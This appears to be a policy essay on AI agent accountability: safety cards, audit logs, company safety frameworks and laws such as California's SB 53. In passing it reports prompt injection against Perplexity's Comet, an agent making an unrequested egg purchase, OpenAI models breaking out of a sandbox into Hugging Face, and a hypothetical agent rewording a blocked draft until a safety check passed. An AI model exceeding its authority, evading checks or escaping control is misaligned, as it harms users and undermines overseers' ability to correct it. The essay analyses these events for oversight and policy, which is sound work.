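Even companies that usually publish cards sometimes release a model without one. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a six-page card about three weeks later. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that the card at first contained nothing about external testing. Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them.

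Google explained that the model was still a preview. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) records that the company planned to publish one detailed report for each model family, after general release. The longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, something it had earlier refused to confirm.

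The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. That seems clearly right for agents, because an agent in preview can spend real money. Operator was still a research preview when it bought the eggs, but OpenAI had published a card for it.

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no card with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, quoted in AllSides, 2025), and OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The argument makes some sense if the card's purpose is to warn of new and dangerous abilities, but it makes less sense for agents. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 for its programming scores, and a company building a coding agent needs to know how well the model resists prompt injection, whether or not a stronger model exists.

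xAI gave no public explanation when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, and xAI did not respond to questions, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Hendrycks's statement also shows why "None found" is the right label for a missing result. The tests may well have existed, but nobody outside could judge them.

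xAI had published a card for Grok 4 by 20 August 2025. *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the version xAI sells to other developers carried out 14% of harmful agent tasks in one benchmark, and that attackers hijacked it in 2% of attempts in another. Both results are blank for the consumer version. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI released a coding model shortly afterwards in violation of its own new safety policy. xAI did publish a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026.

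Critics could embarrass these companies but couldn't force them to publish safety cards. The pressure may have led Google and xAI to publish theirs sooner, but Google had already promised its longer report, and nobody can tell what xAI would have published anyway.

### One email, four parties

Google, OpenAI and xAI make the models they were slow to document, but most companies in the index build agents on other companies' models, mainly from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. How much a good model card makes up for a missing agent card depends on who controls the rest of the agent. Three agents that Staufer and colleagues examine in detail show this.

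| Agent | Who sets it up | What it does without asking | Safety evidence for the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Ordinary steps, but not sensitive ones such as checkout | Its own system card |
| Perplexity Comet, a web browser | Perplexity | The whole task, once it has started | No published evaluations found |
| HubSpot Breeze, a builder of office agents | HubSpot's customer, from templates | Whatever the customer has allowed, when an event triggers it | An outside security test, with no published method or results |

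OpenAI makes the model and scaffold of ChatGPT agent and runs the virtual computer it works on, so OpenAI can test them together, and a user with a complaint knows which company to ask. Perplexity's Comet is harder to assess. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet was open to prompt injection from web pages, and that a crafted link could extract data from connected services. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results for Comet, and the card for an underlying model would not provide them.

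With Breeze, the customer also builds part of the agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that helps show how this affects accountability. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Suppose the company had built the agent on a platform like Breeze, which runs only on OpenAI's models.

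The model developer may well have tested for leaks, as OpenAI did with Astra, but only in its own test applications. It did not decide which records this agent could open. It might be able to see the text that passed through the model, but it would be unlikely to know which customer each line belonged to. It could have prevented the email only if the model had refused to write it or a filter had caught it.

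The platform wrote the template, connected the model to the customer database and, in the case of Breeze, chose the model automatically. HubSpot hired a firm to try to break into Breeze, but that kind of test is meant to find security holes and would probably miss an agent that misuses access it is supposed to have. The platform can require a person to approve each action, which is the default in Breeze, but the customer can run automatic agents without that approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent once it is running. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use.

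The business that deployed the agent chose the records, the trigger and whether anyone had to approve the email. Only that business could have tested the agent on its own data before letting it write to customers. But a small firm that buys a tool with ready-made templates probably has nobody who knows how to run such a test, and it can't inspect the model.

The employee could have stopped the email if the business had kept approval on. If a database change triggered the agent automatically, the employee may have learned of the email only when the recipient complained. The recipient might not even know that an agent wrote it. For 21 of its 30 agents, the index reports no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI, and enterprise platforms generally leave this to their customers.

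Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single entity bears clear responsibility in such chains, which slightly overstates the case for this email. The business decided to let the agent write to customers, and the recipient will naturally complain to the business, regardless of who must pay under the terms of service or a court ruling. But the business can't explain much, because the cause could be the model, the template or its own settings, and it can properly examine only its settings. The two companies that know more have no dealings with the recipient, and even a thorough model card from OpenAI would not change that.

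Shared production also has advantages. Because many agents rely on a few models, evaluators can help many products at once by concentrating on those models. Breeze works mostly with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits the damage it can do outside the company. A platform could also do far more with a card than most do now, such as publishing results for its default settings and for the riskiest settings it allows, much as OpenAI tested Astra with and without its confirmation policy. The business would then know the risk of turning approval off.

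### Tracing an action

To find out which part failed, an investigator first has to connect the action to an agent. Browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Any program can copy another's string, so a website also has to check that the visitor's internet address matches. It can do this for seven of the 30 agents, which have published stable strings and address ranges. Six agents use strings resembling Google Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary visitors.

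A signed request is much harder to fake. ChatGPT agent, the only agent in the index that uses signed requests, attaches a digital signature to each request it sends to a website. OpenAI makes the signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to check that the request came from ChatGPT agent. If Operator had signed its order for eggs this way, the shop could have proved that an agent placed the order, but not whether the user wanted the eggs.

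That requires a log of what happened inside the agent. Nian and colleagues write the outcome of a sound audit as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the verdict on whether the action broke a given rule, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against tampering. If any part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or can't be trusted.

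For the email, s requires the message itself and the records the agent read. A log entry showing only that the agent called the database would not be enough. The context might show that a safety check blocked a first draft and that the agent reworded it until it passed. Without that history, a reader could not distinguish deliberate evasion of the rules from a run that followed them. Filling in r requires a log that links the employee, the agent, the template and any outside tool the agent used.

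Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, suppose a person must approve every email to a customer. If the log has no field for approval, nobody can identify a violation from it, even if it contains a million emails.

The last part, σ, matters because the company that keeps the log may have a reason to alter it. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A company with the only copy could still rebuild the whole chain, so it helps if an outsider holds a copy or a signed fingerprint of it. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident records in only two of the existing approaches they surveyed. Delay is a weak reason to go without such records, since their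 own system, which checks each action and records it before it happens, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

They argue that no agent can be accountable without such records. The egg purchase is a partial counterexample, since a complaint was enough to make OpenAI admit a mistake. But in that case one company ran the whole agent and didn't dispute what had happened. Such an admission is much less likely in a chain of four parties who each have a reason to suspect the others.

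### The cost to privacy

A log detailed enough to explain the leaked email has to contain, or at least point to, the leaked information, so the same data could leak again from the log. The log also records what the employee asked for, approved and rejected, which an employer could use to monitor staff. For a personal agent, the log might cover someone's shopping, messages and medical appointments.

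Identifiers also have drawbacks. A signature containing only "ChatGPT agent" reveals that the visitor is using an agent, and a shop might block it. An identifier for each user would make fraudulent orders easier to trace, but would also let websites link the same person's visits. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant, so websites shouldn't treat it as a crawler. That is a decent argument for letting the agent in, but a weaker one for hiding that it is an agent. Amazon objected to this concealment when it threatened legal action over Comet.

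Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a company may collect, keep and redact evidence. That limit can conflict with checking the rules, since they found that deleting a field to protect someone can make a rule impossible to check. Some of this conflict is avoidable. Checking the approval rule requires only the time of approval and the approver's identity, not the text of the email. Instead of the text, the log could hold a fingerprint of it, which would later show whether a copy produced by the business matched the original. This works badly for short, predictable data such as phone numbers, because anyone with the fingerprint can try every possibility until one matches.

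The companies could also keep their logs separate, with a shared reference number for each task, and combine them only after a complaint. No single company would then hold the full history of what a person had asked an agent to do. But an investigation would depend on every company keeping its part long enough and handing it over when asked.

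## How a card differs from a binding commitment

Even a complete log shows only what an agent did. To argue that a company fell short, a critic also needs a statement of what the company promised to do, and safety cards contain few such promises. A binding commitment is a promise that its maker cannot drop at will and that someone else can enforce, and much of what companies publish about safety only sounds like one.

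### Five kinds of statement

Some statements report the result of a past test, so a developer can't break them as it could break a commitment. Two days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model into helping with a forbidden cyberattack. The figure could be wrong, but if it is correct, it will still be correct for that test even if a later version refuses half as many requests.

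Other statements describe a safeguard that exists now. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it monitors all of the model's tool-using work inside the company and alerts staff who can stop it. This description does not commit OpenAI to continuing the monitoring, though a reader will probably assume that it will continue.

A statement of intent sets a goal without promising to meet it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote about the same monitoring, "We aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes". An alert after 45 minutes would miss that goal without breaking a promise.

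A conditional promise ties an action to a trigger. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would break this promise by continuing development before then.

Developers can also have duties under law or contract. California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 15 days of discovering it (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

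Four questions separate these statements from one another.

| Statement | To whom is it owed? | Can the maker change it alone? | Who decides whether it was kept? | What follows if it was not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a past test | Nobody in particular | It can correct the report | Anyone able to repeat the test | A correction or bad publicity, and perhaps a claim that the company misled people |
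| Present safeguard | Nobody in particular | Yes, by changing the product | Mostly the company | Much the same |
| Statement of intent | Nobody in particular | Yes | The company | Usually nothing |
| Conditional promise | The public, loosely | Usually yes | The company, unless it has named someone else | Criticism, and whatever correction the company chooses |
| Legal or contractual duty | The state or the other party | No | A regulator or court | A penalty, damages or an order |

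The wording of a statement doesn't determine which row it belongs in. If a hospital got OpenAI to put the 30-minute alert into its contract as a requirement, OpenAI would owe the alert to the hospital, someone could rule on whether OpenAI had complied, and OpenAI would face consequences if it hadn't. OpenAI partly separates the two kinds of undertaking. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law.

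A binding duty can still be narrow. According to KQED, the California reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running when its models broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. OpenAI's voluntary promises covered more than the law did, but they were much easier to get out of.

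### How two companies rewrote their promises

Most conditional promises appear in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. A card reports how a particular model measured up against the framework. Two examples of frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, date from 2023, and both companies have since changed them a good deal.

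OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was replaced in April 2025 by the version now in force.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if the risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | At the Critical level, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
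| One test of Critical hacking ability | Attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outsiders will test if OpenAI thinks it warranted and they are available |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No longer a priority |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own |

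The revision also strengthened some commitments. The new definition of Critical hacking ability is easier for a model to meet, so the promise attached to it applies sooner, and OpenAI added safeguards against a model that misbehaves inside the company. OpenAI's stated reasons, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), were a sharper focus on particular risks and stronger requirements for what counts as minimising them. OpenAI replaced the drills with continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

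The promise of an audit weakened most. In 2023 OpenAI said that auditors would check its results, though at intervals its own advisers would set. Now it decides each time whether to invite any auditors. The limit on release also became vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, praises the clearer structure but objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, although the earlier limit of "medium" risk also depended on OpenAI's judgement.

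The clause about competitors got the most attention. Fortune (2025) reported that it could allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and that experts were split on the new framework as a whole. The clause's conditions are fairly strict as written, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

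Anthropic removed more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge when it took effect on February 24, 2026.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also turned some of its own targets into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting a model from theft. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, though its first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative". In place of its conditional promise to pause, Anthropic offered Risk Reports, which assess overall risk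 more broadly than a system card does and come with rules for outside review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of non-binding goals.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that more than two years with the policy had taught it a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer repeated in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

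OpenAI may now relax its safeguards if a rival's are laxer, as long as its own remain stricter than the rival's, while Anthropic commits to matching a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8 and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

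KQED reported in July 2026 on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, while suggesting in public that they were open to pausing. Anthropic had already confirmed that it would "no longer abide by" its commitment to pause. The finding is less clear-cut for OpenAI, which still had a promise to halt. The 2023 version required sufficient safeguards to be in place, while the 2025 clause requires only that OpenAI has specified them. However, another passage in the 2025 document does require safeguards during development, so how much OpenAI weakened the promise depends on which passage one reads.

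### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt faced its first real test in the summer of 2026. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that, equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems and build working attacks that exploit them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

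After the Hugging Face breach, several outsiders argued that OpenAI's models had already met the definition. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who thought the unreleased model involved looked "awfully like" a match. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, said a plain reading supported the same conclusion, because the system had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* made a similar case based on the test about unknown flaws.

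The breach fits that test less well than it fits the one about new attacks from a general goal. Breaking into one company does not show that a model can break into many well-defended systems, and Johnson admitted that "all severity levels" might require something worse, such as deep control of a computer's operating system. Even under the second test, someone would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson promised a review and a technical report.

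On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It placed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, at the lower High level. It later called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that the unreleased model in the breach had not qualified. OpenAI did not explain why in either announcement.

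The evidence it gave for Astra suggests one possible reason. In expert-led tests, Astra combined flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. It also built an attack that escaped a browser's defences when the browser opened a file. This is close to the more severe kind of attack that Johnson had said the definition might require.

OpenAI then slowed down but did not stop. It had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the breach. From August 7 it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) but continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on August 28, designated Astra as Critical on September 1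 and released it on September 3.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. A strict reader would say that all development should have stopped by August 7, when OpenAI had strong evidence but unfinished safeguards. OpenAI can answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, and that by the time it did, the safeguards were in place and there was no longer any reason to halt. The framework supports this answer because it calls for work on safeguards to start before a formal finding. Starting early is sensible engineering, but it also lets a company avoid ever having to halt by finishing its safeguards before it makes the finding.

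A statement of intent in the same document fared worse. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the existing rules. This had no consequences, as one would expect with a statement of intent.

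The framework probably had some effect. OpenAI kept the threshold unchanged when a valuable model approached it, published the finding within a day of reaching it, and accepted real overhead, including monitoring that it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. However, the breach had just embarrassed the company, which might have done much of this without any framework. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, which is plausible but hard to check.

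### Who had the authority to decide

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group only advises, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot stall it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework go through the same process. Employees may report suspected violations, which OpenAI investigates itself.

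The board is a forum in Bovens's sense, so OpenAI's promise to halt is more than a press release. But OpenAI both makes that promise to the public and polices it on the public's behalf. Calvin could ask whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label, and OpenAI could decline to answer.

A company can also reorganize the people who do the checking. In 2023 OpenAI assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to test for catastrophic risks and send monthly reports to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies this and says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts senior staff now divide the work by subject, but they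 differ on whether a team still exists, and an outsider has no good way to find out.

### Should a company be able to change its promises?

The best argument for revisable promises comes from the Astra case. In 2023 OpenAI called its risk levels "speculative" and expected to refine them. Its original test for unknown flaws covered "all software projects", which almost no imaginable model could satisfy. If OpenAI had been unable to change that wording, Astra might well have stayed below that part of the threshold. A promise written before the technology exists will contain mistakes, and some of them will make it too weak.

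A company that could never take back a promise would make fewer of them, or would word them so cautiously that they meant nothing. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish its first framework in 2023. If frameworks had been treated as more binding, the public might have had less to cite when holding the companies to account.

Anthropic's argument about competition is different because it doesn't depend on new knowledge about the risks. PC Gamer reports that in the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is worth having only if the developer keeps it when pausing becomes hard.

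Critics also dispute what Anthropic had promised. The new version's lead author points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, one reader replies that Anthropic clearly presented the old policy as unconditional. If Anthropic meant to pause only when others made similar promises, the reader argues, it could have written that. The reader's argument is stronger, because a right to amend a policy is different from a condition in it, and people who relied on the pledge had no reason to treat the two as the same.

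The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but credits it for admitting this openly, which he considers much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release. That suggests a middle way, in which a company may change its promises but only under set conditions. Mavračić's policy cards, which set rules for an agent while it runs, offer a useful model because every exception to a rule must name who approved it, give a reason and expire after a fixed time. A company could apply the same requirements to exceptions from its own commitments, and these exceptions would be more credible if someone outside the company approved them.

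None of this would remove Anthropic's worry about competitors, but a law that applied to every large developer might. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, which it had begun to do more widely itself. The request would strengthen a law that OpenAI had lobbied against a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, pointed out that such a rule could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if it came to apply to them, since they would find the cost harder to bear. He added that the protections might be needed anyway.

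## Laws that require safety disclosures

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

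SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader first bill and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which SB 53 followed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before Newsom signed the bill, describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and lists 13 ways legislators had recently narrowed it.

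### What California requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), most duties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

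A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds or decide which safeguards are good enough, so a company can comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

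The company can also change its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company could therefore apparently relax a rule, release a model under it and tell the public a few weeks later. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. At most, Anthropic would have had to publish the change and give reasons, and it did both. The law strengthens a voluntary promise by letting a court decide whether the company kept it and impose a penalty if it didn't.

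The second main duty is to publish a transparency report whenever a frontier developer releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role outsiders played and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put all this in a system card or model card, which makes part of an otherwise voluntary document compulsory.

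SB 53 requires only a fairly small part of Astra's safety card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra can help with biological weapons or break into well-defended systems are clearly relevant to that definition, but Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions is not. OpenAI could stop publishing that rate without breaking SB 53, so publishing the figures most useful to someone whose agent buys groceries is still voluntary.

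The duty also applies to the model, not the agent. If a company puts a model it has already released into a new scaffold with email access and a bank card, the result probably does not count as a substantially modified model. The company's own framework has to explain what it counts as a substantial modification. OpenAI's test results for Dots may therefore have been more than the law required.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as cards. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably protect a claim based on a careful biology test that was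 later found to have a configuration error, but probably not a sincere claim that a model was harmless if the company had never checked.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

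### The $1 million cap

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it makes a banned statement or fails to publish a required document, report a serious incident or follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so users, rivals and watchdog groups can complain but can't take the company to court under the law. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under SB 53 but face no fine under it for ignoring those duties.

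Every company that can be fined had revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill previously had a $10 million cap and a $100 million revenue threshold. Together, these would have allowed a penalty of about 10% of revenue for the smallest company classed as large, fifty times the share in the final version.

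Several violations could bring a larger total penalty, though the law doesn't explain how to count them. A misleading claim that appears in a card, a blog post and an interview might be one violation or three. Even so, a few million dollars seems unlikely to change a decision about a model that may earn billions. The embarrassment of a court finding that it broke its own safety rules might matter more to a company, especially one that sells to hospitals and banks.

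### Agent builders outside the law

HubSpot's Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. If HubSpot trains no frontier model itself, SB 53 doesn't require it to publish anything about Breeze, however large its revenue. The same is true of any other company that builds its agent on someone else's model, as most developers in the AI Agent Index do. In the example of the leaked customer email, OpenAI would be the only party with duties under SB 53, but one leaked email is far too small a harm to count as a catastrophic risk.

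A company that only lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model probably isn't covered by the law. The original training run counts towards the model's total computing power, but the definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

Because the threshold measures computing power rather than ability, the law can also miss developers at the top of the market. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computation can fall below 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature would have to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered.

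Customers may still get some of this information by contract. The National Law Review advises businesses that buy AI to ask their suppliers for transparency reports and prompt notice of incidents. This is sensible advice for a large bank, but a small firm that accepts standard terms is unlikely to get anything extra. Colorado's 2024 AI law instead places duties on both the developers and the deployers of systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Such a law can apply to a company that doesn't train its own models, but only for those decisions.

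### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally designed separately from California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced its text with one very close to California's. The definitions, the framework, the report at release and the good-faith exception are nearly identical, but New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach.

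The larger difference is in who runs the system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers, and lets it write further rules, including new publication requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model is dangerous. The Act, as it now stands in the state's business law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

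Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties following a year later. The disclosure provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, mostly repeat California's but require summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which would help anyone comparing companies. Illinois also adds a yearly outside audit. The start date for transparency reports is less clear. The National Law Review gives January 2028, but the earlier text has a 2028 date for the framework and the audit and none for the reports.

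The EU's AI Act puts more weight on disclosure to regulators. Companies that make general-purpose models must keep technical documentation ready for the European Commission's AI Office, and must explain a model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. The second duty, which SB 53 lacks, could help a company like HubSpot. Companies must also test models with "systemic risk" and reduce those risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold.

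A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. It has to publish summaries only to the extent needed to assess or reduce that risk, so the public may get much less detail than the regulator.

| Law | Start | What the public sees | What goes to the regulator | Maximum penalty |
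|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with the framework from 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same as New York | As in New York |
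| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from August 2, 2025, fines from August 2, 2026 | A summary of training data and, under the Code, safety summaries where needed | Technical documentation on request and, under the Code, full frameworks and model reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are fixed sums, while the maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

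### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

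The dispute was over when the framework requires safeguards meant to stop a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's model had that rating, and the company appeared to have released it without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the critics had misread it. It had tried to clarify the wording in the card published with the model, which said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and so did not need the safeguards. It based this on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory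 Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

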